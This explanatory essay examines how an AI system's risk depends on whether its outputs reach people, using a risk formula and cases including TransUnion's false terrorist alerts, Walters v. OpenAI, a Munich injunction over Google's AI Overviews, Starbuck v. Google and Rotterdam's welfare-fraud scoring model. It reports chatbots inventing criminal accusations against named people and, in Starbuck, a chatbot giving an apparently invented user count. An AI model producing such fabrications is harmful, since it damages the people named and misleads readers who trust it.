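# How much the risk of an AI system depends on whether its outputs become public

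## What it means for an AI output to be public, and how that enters a risk estimate

AI systems produce scores, labels, rankings, text, images and actions, and some of these are wrong or harmful. An output may stay inside the organisation that runs the system, go to a single user, or appear on a page that anyone can open. How much the system's danger depends on this difference matters in practice, because anyone assessing its safety has to choose whether to start with where its outputs go or with its capability, meaning what tests show the model can do, whoever uses it.

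A model that sorts benefit claims might wrongly label one claimant a probable fraud. If the label stays in a file that nobody opens, nothing happens to her. If it puts her name on an official's work list, the official may stop her payments, and may be the only person who reads the label. If it appears beside her name on a public page, neighbours and employers can find it, though possibly none of them will look. The model makes the same mistake in all three cases and would get the same score on an accuracy test.

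### What "public" can mean

The word "public" conflates who can see an output, how many people do see it, and whether anyone acts on it. Material that anyone can see often reaches few people or none. In the quarter covered by Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, an undated page of statistics, YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos for breaking its rules. Nearly 55% of them had no views when they were removed, and 1.27% had more than 10,000. The median YouTube video has 39 views, according to *How big is YouTube?*, a blog post about a random sample of the site. IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats*, citing a 2023 study by McGrady and colleagues, reports that 3.67% of videos reach 10,000 views and that these videos receive 93.61% of all views.

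Reach is the number of people who see an output, or all the outputs of a system taken together. (Platforms mostly count views, which overstates reach a little, since one person can watch twice.)

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a summary of American law on civil wrongs, distinguishes "publication" from "publicity". In defamation law, publication happens as soon as a statement reaches any third person, even if it is never made available to the public. To sue over the disclosure of private facts, a person must show publicity, which means the facts were told to the public at large, or to so many people that they are substantially certain to become public knowledge. Telling one person or a small group is not enough, but printing the fact in a newspaper is, even one with a small circulation. It is less clear how this test would apply to a web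 page that nobody visits. The wrong of intrusion, such as opening someone's private mail, requires no audience.

The claimant on the work list is exposed to her label in the risk analyst's sense, even though nobody publicises anything about her and she may never see the label herself. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) defines exposure as being subject to a source of risk, with asbestos as its example. For AI, exposure is contact between an output and the people it can affect, whether they read it or someone else judges them by it. The exposure pathway is the route by which the output reaches them, such as a search page, a public reply or an official's work list.

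The term "exposure pathway" comes from environmental health. *Exposure Pathway Categories*, guidance from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, divides a pathway into five elements: a source of contamination, a way for it to travel, a point where people meet it, a route into the body, and the people themselves. The pathway is complete if all five are present, potential if any is unconfirmed, and eliminated if any is missing and will stay missing. In the agency's example, a solvent plant opens in 1983 and soon has large spills. Three nearby residents drink from private wells. They first test the water in 2015, find a solvent in it, and switch to the public supply in 2020. The pathway is eliminated before 1983, potential from 1983 to 2015 because nobody knows when the solvent reached the wells, complete from 2015 to 2020, and eliminated again afterwards.

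The unread file is like those wells before 2015. The wrong label exists, but we don't know whether it will reach anyone. A clerk may open the file next year, or someone may merge the database with the one that feeds the work list. The pathway therefore remains potential until somebody deletes the label or cuts the link. ATSDR also warns that a complete pathway need not lead to illness, which depends on dose and duration, among other things. Likewise, a label that is read need not cause harm, because the official may check the claim and ignore the label.

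### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Official definitions of risk usually combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) sets out a definition of this form from the EU's AI Act, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) finds almost the same words in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide behind many product-safety standards. With only these two factors, an output's audience is counted only as part of the likelihood. Specialists in natural disasters need to consider who is exposed as a separate factor, because they can do little about the weather but a good deal about where people live.

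Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard (the thing that may cause harm), exposure (the people and property in its path) and vulnerability (how susceptible these are to damage). PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on a United Nations disaster-risk site, compares two Category 5 typhoons from late 2013. Lekima's winds peaked at about 240 kilometres an hour, and it affected no people or property. Haiyan's winds peaked at 315, and it affected 11 million people, with more than 6,000 casualties and losses above $1.5 billion. The storms differed in strength as well as exposure, but Lekima affected no one because no one was in its path. Vulnerability can matter as much as exposure, since exposed people may be well protected. It may hardly matter in extreme events such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which endangered everyone in its path, rich or poor.

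*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies this division to AI as Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. In its example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. For the mislabelled claimant, a more accurate model would reduce the hazard, keeping unchecked labels off the work list would reduce the exposure, and a hearing before any payment stops would reduce her vulnerability. The paper adds that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation is more a list of factors to consider than a formula for calculation. The Society for Risk Analysis gives a computable version, which multiplies the probability of the hazard, the probability of exposure given the hazard, and the expected damage given both.

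An AI output can do harm even if only one person reads it, as when a judge reads an assessment of someone's risk of reoffending. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) apply a similar scheme, borrowed from climate research, to a system that makes such assessments. They list opacity and poor training data among the hazards. They count the legal principles at stake, such as equality and the right of defence, as exposure, and factors such as ethnicity, economic conditions and education as vulnerability.

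(Usage does vary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts exposure as a part of vulnerability and measures it by how far an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it.)

A list of a model's faults is not enough to estimate its risk. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) draws on safety engineering, where a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk estimate also requires a probability and a severity. Both depend on the conditions in which the system operates. Khlaaf argues that such estimates have become intractable for general-purpose models because they are released without defined operating conditions and have too many possible applications.

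### An estimate of expected harm

For a system with known uses, the same factors give a rough formula:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × people exposed per error × chance that each believes or acts on it × severity, less what someone corrects in time

The first two terms give the number of errors, which is the hazard. The third term is exposure. The chance that someone believes or acts on an error, together with the severity, corresponds to vulnerability.

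Suppose a private system sorts 100,000 items and gets 5% of them wrong, and one person reads each result. That makes 5,000 errors and 5,000 exposures to error. A publisher's system puts out 1,000 labels and gets 1% of them wrong, but 10,000 different people see each label, so its ten errors lead to 100,000 exposures. The publisher's system has one-fifth the error rate and makes one five-hundredth as many errors, but it exposes people to error 20 times as often.

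The ranking can reverse again once the remaining terms are included. Suppose the sorter's reader is an official who acts on half of the wrong labels, while one in ten of the publisher's viewers believes the page's content. Suppose also that a wrongly stopped payment is 50 times as bad as one stranger's false belief. These numbers are invented, and the last is a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

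| | Private sorter | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Errors | 5,000 | 10 |
| People exposed per error | 1 | 10,000 |
| Exposures to error | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of belief or action | 50% | 10% |
| Errors believed or acted on, counted per person | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Severity of each | 50 | 1 |
| Expected harm before correction | 125,000 | 10,000 |

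Now the sorter is 12.5 times as harmful. The two would be equally harmful if the stopped payment were four times as bad as the stranger's belief, and below that ratio the publisher is more harmful. The totals also don't show who bears the harm. The publisher's errors affect ten people, each labelled before a large audience, while the sorter's affect up to 5,000 people, half of whom lose a payment.

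The figure of 10,000 views per label is the least reliable part of the example. Online engagement is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few items take most of the attention, and *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes this pattern as remarkably consistent across platforms and types of content. If the publisher's labels drew attention the way YouTube videos do, and errors fell among them at random, there would be about a 69% chance that none of the ten wrong labels reached 10,000 views. The publisher would look harmless most of the time, but occasionally a single wrong label would reach a huge audience. Errors may not fall at random, however, because the same survey suggests that ranking mechanisms can favour emotional and polarising posts, as false accusations often are.

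The effect of a correction on risk depends on the share of exposures, or of decisions, that it comes early enough to prevent. People tend to judge it by elapsed time instead, which can mislead. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) points out that a piece of hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than one seen ten times in half an hour. If the publisher withdraws its ten labels after half their views, the 10,000 in the table falls to 5,000, however long that took. Ferrigno and colleagues treat this as a separate term called "response". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* instead divides the whole risk by the "ability to cope", and adds that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system.

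The terms also affect one another. Publishing an output exposes more people to any error in it, but one of them may notice the error, so it can be corrected sooner.

### Three kinds of harm

Some harms grow with the audience. The standard example is damage to a reputation, where the estimate depends on how many people are exposed. Facebook (2019) based its main safety statistic, prevalence, on the idea that content causes harm on the internet "by being seen". Prevalence is the share of all views that fall on content breaking the rules, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. Meta still uses it, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.15–0.16% of views on Facebook, down from 0.19–0.20% a quarter earlier. The figures depend on human labelling, and Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes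 in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. Prevalence also counts every view equally, though for someone whose reputation is damaged, one view by her employer probably matters more than a thousand by strangers.

An output causes harm through a decision when someone acts on it and harms the person it concerns, even if nobody else sees it. The output then usually has one reader, so counting readers is almost no help in estimating the risk. If ten more officials saw the work list, the claimant would still lose the same payment. The risk depends on how many errors the system makes, how likely the official is to follow the label, how severe the decision is, and how likely the claimant is to win an appeal before the rent is due. Facebook's premise fails for this kind of harm, and a prevalence statistic would wrongly put the private sorter's risk near zero.

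A third kind, harm through one recipient, needs only one person to receive an output. Help with building a weapon is the usual example. The estimate should use the chance that at least one reader is both able and willing to follow the instructions. Multiplying by the size of the audience is misleading, because nearly everyone who reads them will do nothing with them. If each of n people has a chance q of being able and willing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is both is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at one in a million, this chance is about 0.1% for an audience of a thousand, 63% for a million, and nearly 100% for ten million. Increasing the audience to a hundred million adds almost nothing to the chance that the harm happens at all. If the person asking is already able and willing, q is close to one for that person, and a private conversation is enough.

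An average is also a poor summary of such a risk. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has an expected value of one death, the same as a single certain death, but few people would plan for the two in the same way. The Society for Risk Analysis cautions that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* calls the risk of frequent, low-severity events extensive and the risk of rarer, high-severity events intensive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a method from Kaplan and Garrick in 1981 that avoids averaging by listing each scenario with its own likelihood and consequences. For harm through one recipient, the consequences depend largely on how much help the model can give, and a developer can test that before release without knowing who will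 ask for it.

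## False labels on named people: credit files, a chatbot answer and search summaries in court

A defamation claim normally requires publication, which in law means that at least one person other than the subject read the statement. Since 2021, courts in the United States and Germany have applied this requirement, or comparable rules, to software that attached false accusations to named people and companies. The cases range from credit files that no lender read, to a chatbot answer that one person read, to search summaries that anyone could bring up with the right search.

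### Terrorist alerts in 8,185 credit files

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, collects financial information about individuals and sells reports on them to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it began offering these clients an additional service that warned them if a customer might be on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list, and Americans generally may not do business with anyone on it. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, ignoring details such as birth dates and middle initials, and put an alert on the customer's credit report if the names matched. The software was far simpler than a modern AI model, but like many AI systems it labeled people, and the labels could be wrong.

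TransUnion had early warning of the problem. Justice Clarence Thomas describes it in his dissent in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court case about these alerts (full text on FindLaw). In 2005 a customer, Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued because TransUnion had matched her with a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The alert had stayed in place for years despite her attempts to have it removed. A jury awarded her $50,000 in actual damages and $750,000 in punitive damages (a judge later cut the punitive part to $100,000), and urged the company, in a note on the verdict form, to revamp its business practices. TransUnion then began to require an exact match of names and changed the word "match" to "potential match", but it still did not compare birth dates.

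In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman refused to sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name. The next day Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The company sent him a copy without the alert, then told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

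Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports with alerts on 1,853 of them to potential creditors in those seven months. The files of the other 6,332 had stayed inside the company during that time. A jury awarded every member of the class the same amount, about $7,300. An appeals court reduced the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

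The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the 6,332 people could not sue for damages in federal court over the errors in their files. The ruling concerns who may bring such a suit, not how risky TransUnion's system was. Both sides assumed, for the purposes of the case, that the company had broken the law on accuracy for all 8,185.

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only actual "cases" and "controversies". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, took this to mean that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given her a right to sue. Physical injury or loss of money is enough, and so is a less tangible harm that closely resembles one for which American courts have traditionally allowed suits. For a false terrorist alert, the closest traditional claim is defamation, which requires publication. The 1,853 met this test because businesses had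 received their reports. They did not have to show that anyone had refused them credit, and only Ramirez gave evidence about what had happened to him. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was literally true, but Kavanaugh thought the label "potential terrorist" was close enough to "terrorist".

Kavanaugh compared the alerts on the 6,332 to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. He wrote that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone".

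The plaintiffs also argued that the alerts had put them at risk of later disclosure. Kavanaugh answered that someone who faces an imminent and substantial risk can seek a court order to prevent the harm, but that the risk by itself does not justify damages. He gave the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, which would not ordinarily give her a reason to sue. He left open whether knowing about a risk could itself cause harm, such as distress, because these plaintiffs had not shown that they even knew about the alerts. He also found the risk of disclosure too speculative on the evidence.

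That last finding is hard to reconcile with the numbers. The plaintiffs claimed damages for 46 months, and in just seven of those months creditors received reports on 22.6% of the class. If TransUnion had sent reports at the same rate in the other 39 months, independently for each person, creditors would have received reports on about 4,800 of the 6,332. That estimate is probably too high, because everyone in the class had asked for a copy of their file during the seven months, and people often do that when they are about to apply for credit. But at a third of the rate, the figure would still be about 2,400. Kavanaugh called the plaintiffs' version of this argument serious, but he rejected it because they had to prove at trial that reports had been sent, and their lawyers could have contacted the class members to find out.

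Justice Elena Kagan asked in her own dissent why it was "so speculative" that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. Thomas, whose dissent Kagan and two other justices joined, objected to the majority's whole approach. He read history as allowing anyone to sue over the violation of a right that belongs to them personally, even without further damage, and he argued that the law on credit reporting gave each consumer such a right. Kagan did not go quite that far. Thomas also argued that the 6,332 had suffered harm even by the majority's standard, because outside firms had printed and mailed the letters, and older courts had found publication where the only recipient was a telegraph company or a stenographer. He added that common sense is enough to see that a letter identifying you as a potential terrorist is harmful.

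The majority addressed the printing firms in a footnote. It said many courts had not counted disclosure within a company or to a printer as publication, which generally requires that somebody read the document and not merely process it. This requirement could matter a good deal for AI systems, because one program's output often goes straight into another, which can stop a payment without any human reading the label.

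At the start of 2011, a risk analyst would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently. The same software had made the same kind of mistake about everyone in them, and comparing birth dates would probably have prevented most of the mistakes in both. People ended up in different groups because only some of their reports went to a creditor within the seven months. In terms of exposure pathways, the pathway was complete for the 1,853 and potential for the 6,332, and the majority allows damages only for a complete one. That may be a reasonable rule for awarding damages afterward, since time usually reveals who was hurt, but it is much less useful for deciding beforehand whether to run the system.

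### One reader who did not believe the answer

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case, the false accusation left the system, but there was little evidence that it reached more than one person. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT invented a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl already knew something about the real lawsuit. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025), he found within an hour and a half of further research that the summary was false.

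OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that a ChatGPT answer is not publication. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court refused without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent grounds, none of which was that the answer had reached only one reader.

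Cason first found that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Goldman quotes her reasoning at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gives "flat-out fictional responses", and he had seen repeated warnings about errors. The lawsuit was also more recent than the material that version of ChatGPT could access. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

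She also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would produce false statements. Cason replied that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, and so would not be a negligence standard. Walters was also a public figure. By his own account, his radio programme attracts an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. An American public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this.

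Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. The ABA Journal reports that he could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a correction or retraction.

The outcome fits the harm, which was close to nil, but it depended a lot on who the reader was. An employer without Riehl's experience might have believed the same sentence and turned Walters down for a job. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach us much about future ones, and points out that if standard warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Tedone doubts that the warnings will always matter so much, because people who trust AI more will check it less.

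English law addresses the size of the harm more directly. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 requires actual or likely serious harm to the claimant's reputation, and Tedone expects that this would be hard to prove if the statement's only reader did not believe it. She also points out that, unlike newspapers, chatbots can give users different answers to similar questions, so it is difficult to say how widely a given statement has been published. Riehl's chat had one reader, but ChatGPT might have given other users a similar story about Walters, or none at all, so his chat alone is weak evidence of how widely the error spread.

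### Search summaries about two Munich publishers

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google shows to a very large public with its search results. In January 2026 they contained false claims about a Munich publishing house and one of its companies. The claims appeared in searches for the publishing house's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One version began by confirming that the company was known for dubious business practices. Across two versions, the text described subscription traps, bills for services after phone calls that never took place, and frequent changes of name to avoid identification, and it gave advice to supposed victims. The system had apparently mixed up the publishers with other firms. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning about another business, which did not mention either publisher.

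The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still brought up a similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. News of the ruling spread in June.

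The main dispute was whether AI Overviews were Google's own statements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine merely helps people find other people's pages, so its operator has to act only after receiving notice of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews, but the Munich court classed them as Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the Overviews use their own wording, they contained claims that none of the sources made, and the search-engine rule would have left the publishers without a legal remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made. The court added that Google can check an Overview against its sources without contacting anyone, and that people can use the internet well without Overviews.

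Google argued that the links showed users where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI text blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The Overview could be understood on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court also observed that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

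Google also submitted bad customer reviews of the publishing house. The court found that these concerned poor service and did not support the claims about subscription traps. It gave Google's interest in freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion, which did not express anyone's conviction. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a supposed link with a debt collection company, which they had not shown to be false. The other concerned a statement that did not appear in either Overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw.

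By the time of the hearing, a newer Overview warned users not to confuse the publishing house with a dubious firm. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would show the old claims again.

The interim injunction is provisional, and the court awarded no damages. The publishers relied partly on a sworn statement to show that they had no connection with the other firms. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google disagreed with the decision, described the errors as "specific and narrow", and planned to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the theory of liability more remarkable. According to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc,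 2026), that theory could apply to every AI system that answers questions if it survives.

The court found it sufficient that Google had displayed the Overviews' claims in response to a search and that the claims could seriously damage the publishers' business. It did not count viewers. The evidence that the Overviews had appeared consisted of emails with copies attached and a printout of a results page. The audience may have been quite small, since few people search for a publishing house together with the word "scam", but someone who does is probably a customer deciding whether to buy or cancel.

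### The number in *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, says false statements about him reached millions of people. He sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, for $15 million according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He had already sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

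No court has yet tested Starbuck's account. He alleges that in December 2023 he found Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, linking him to a notorious white supremacist. He complained on X, and a Google employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck sent two notices to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025, which included invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not claim that these statements are true. Its spokesman said the lawsuit mostly concerned errors by Bard that the company had addressed in 2023.

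Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the decision does not establish anything about what Google's systems did.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. Adams pointed to two people who, Starbuck alleges, approached him in 2025 about claims they had got from a Google AI tool. One of them apparently believed that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. Starbuck also alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that Google's AI, when questioned, produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly rely on this number while accusing the system of constant fabrication.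 Adams let the number stand for now because the system might track its users and might have reported the figure correctly.

The figure is very weak evidence of reach, because a chatbot normally has no access to records of other users' conversations and often invents precise numbers. Google's own logs would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask the company for evidence. Adams warned that Starbuck may find it hard to prove who received the statements. Starbuck's lawyer accepted that the two people who approached him would eventually have to give their names and testify.

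Google also relied on *Walters*. Adams found that case different because Cason had ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he had read, while there was no evidence yet of which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also does not require that a recipient believed the statement, only that a third person would understand it as defamatory.

Adams also did not rule out Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. Starbuck's source for this claim, too, is the chatbot.

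### How well publication tracks harm

| Label | Known readers | Known effect | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransUnion: 1,853 people | At least one business each | Ramirez could not buy a car; nothing known about the others | Could sue for damages |
| TransUnion: 6,332 people | No creditor within seven months | Unknown | Could not sue for damages over their files in federal court |
| Walters | One journalist | None | Lost |
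| Munich publishers | Nobody counted | Nobody measured it | Won an interim injunction |
| Starbuck | Two unnamed people, allegedly; 2.8 million, according to a chatbot | Alleged distress and fear of attack | Case continues |

Defamation law's publication requirement depends only on whether the number of people exposed in the estimate of expected harm is greater than zero, so one reader satisfies it just as 2.8 million do. Other requirements cover the rest of the estimate, which is why *Walters* was decided on belief, fault and damage. American courts will presume that somebody read an article in a newspaper or magazine in circulation. A chatbot's answer has no circulation figure, and usually only the company that runs the chatbot has records that could show how many people received it.

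When the audience is very small, its size predicts almost nothing about the harm. The Nissan salesman and Riehl were each a single reader of a false label produced by software. The salesman trusted the label and had the power to refuse a sale, so Ramirez lost the car. Riehl distrusted what he read and took no action against Walters. Although the majority analysed the alerts as a kind of defamation, the harm to Ramirez at the dealership came mainly from the salesman's decision.

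The law also has trouble with harm that a label does to the person it describes. Ramirez cancelled his trip after reading letters addressed only to him, and sending a letter only to its subject does not count as publication. Yet telling the subject is often the best way to get an error corrected. TransUnion did this badly because, according to Thomas, its letter did not reveal that the alert was on the person's credit report or explain how to dispute it. So creditors did not see the false labels on the 6,332 people's files during those seven months, but those people, who were best able to spot the mistake, had little chance to do so. An assessment that rated TransUnion more favorably because those files had low exposure would have missed this problem.

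Both the American and the German judges were readier to act on risk when the claimant sought an injunction to prevent future harm than when the claimant sought damages for past harm. Kavanaugh accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of disclosure can justify an injunction. The Munich court granted one against text that had already disappeared. A safety assessment also deals with future harm, so the conditions for an injunction are a better model for it than the unsent letter in the drawer.

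The comparison with a letter works much better for a file that nobody uses than for an organisation that acts on its own labels. Suppose a bank ran TransUnion's name matching on its own customers and closed the accounts of those who matched. A customer could lose her account without any outsider seeing the alert, and many American courts would not treat its circulation among the bank's staff as publication. She might have a claim under some other law, and Kavanaugh's opinion counts a loss of money as concrete harm whether or not anything was published, but a test based only on publication would not cover her case. Dutch authorities used welfare-fraud scores in much this way, without publishing them.

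## Dutch welfare-fraud scores: internal sorting that was never published

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, scored each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients on how likely they were to be breaking the rules. The city did not publish the scores, and few recipients knew they had one, but keeping the scores internal did not make the system low-risk.

### How a score led to an investigation

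The consultancy Accenture built the first version of the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later obtained the model, the software used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationship history, money problems, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. It ran this information through 500 decision trees. Each tree was a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions leading to a number, and each corrected for mistakes made by the trees before it. The combined numbers gave a score between 0 and 1. The city had trained the model on 12,707 people it had investigated earlier, about half of whom had broken a rule. Because those records did not separate fraud from honest mistakes, the score did not distinguish between them.

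Rotterdam then ranked everyone by score. People in the top tenth could be investigated, and the city selected an average of about 1,000 of them a year. Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a WIRED article, reports that the city investigated up to 6,000 people a year and that the model picked at most a third of them. Officials chose others at random or by theme, such as single men living in one neighbourhood.

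Hardly anyone saw the system's results. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) describes the procedure for the city's 2017 trial. The project team gave the enforcement department a list of coded citizen numbers. Staff there removed anyone they could not sensibly investigate, for instance because the person no longer received a benefit, and passed the rest to investigators. The list mixed high scorers with people chosen at random, and the investigators did not know which were which. A score could therefore lead to an investigation without the investigator seeing it.

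Some investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address. In others, investigators visited people's homes, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit. The model selected Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of about 60, in 2021. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. Ceelie, whom the city had also investigated in 2015, says the experience drove her to suicidal thoughts.

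Rotterdam said in its defence that the model only helped to select people and that an employee always investigated them. The interior minister passed this on to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022). Some laws exempt preparatory sorting from their stricter requirements. Human review protected Ceelie's benefit but could not spare her the investigation, which was the harm in her case.

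Accounts of the case sometimes exaggerate the model's role. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, writes that the city used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model scored tens of thousands, but only a few thousand were investigated because of their scores, and officials decided what happened to their benefits. Investigations that didn't involve the model could also be harsh. A man WIRED calls Oran came under suspicion in 2018 during a check on single men. The city withheld €6,000 from his benefits over a family loan, and he didn't clear his name in court until June 2021.

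The trial compared cases the model scored highly with cases chosen at random. Investigators ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the 151 high-scoring cases and 30.7% of the 101 random ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The difference was much clearer for ended benefits alone, at 22.5% against 8.9%. The city concluded that the model worked, although investigators took neither step in about 60% of the high-scoring cases.

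According to later internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection, and random checks found some violation in about 21% of cases. If that means the model was right about 32% of the time, then about 680 of every 1,000 people it selected for investigation would have done nothing wrong, compared with 790 under random selection. The model may therefore have slightly reduced the number of pointless investigations, but the more serious objection is that it concentrated investigations on certain groups.

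### What journalists found in the model

Lighthouse Reports (2023) says that it and its partners made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead, but it accidentally left the underlying records, without names, in the file with the charts.

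The journalists could now test how each characteristic affected a score. They made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and changed nothing else. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cut-off for the riskiest tenth. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as people with good Dutch. When every record described a migrant mother, more than 26% exceeded the cut-off, over five times as many as when every record described a single Dutch man.

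Some of the model's faults came from its data. Age affected the score more than anything else, and young people scored high, but the training records included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the software also recorded any caseworker comment as 1 and an empty comment box as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

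These tests could not show whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of its earlier investigations. A group's higher score is not in itself a prediction error, but it may still be unlawful. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high-risk by language to be indirect discrimination. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias. The model's code included a ready-made test for bias, which the city never ran.

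### The childcare-benefits scandal

Rotterdam's model ran during a much larger national scandal. The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents a childcare allowance, wrongly accused many of them of fraud. Counts range from more than 20,000 families to nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

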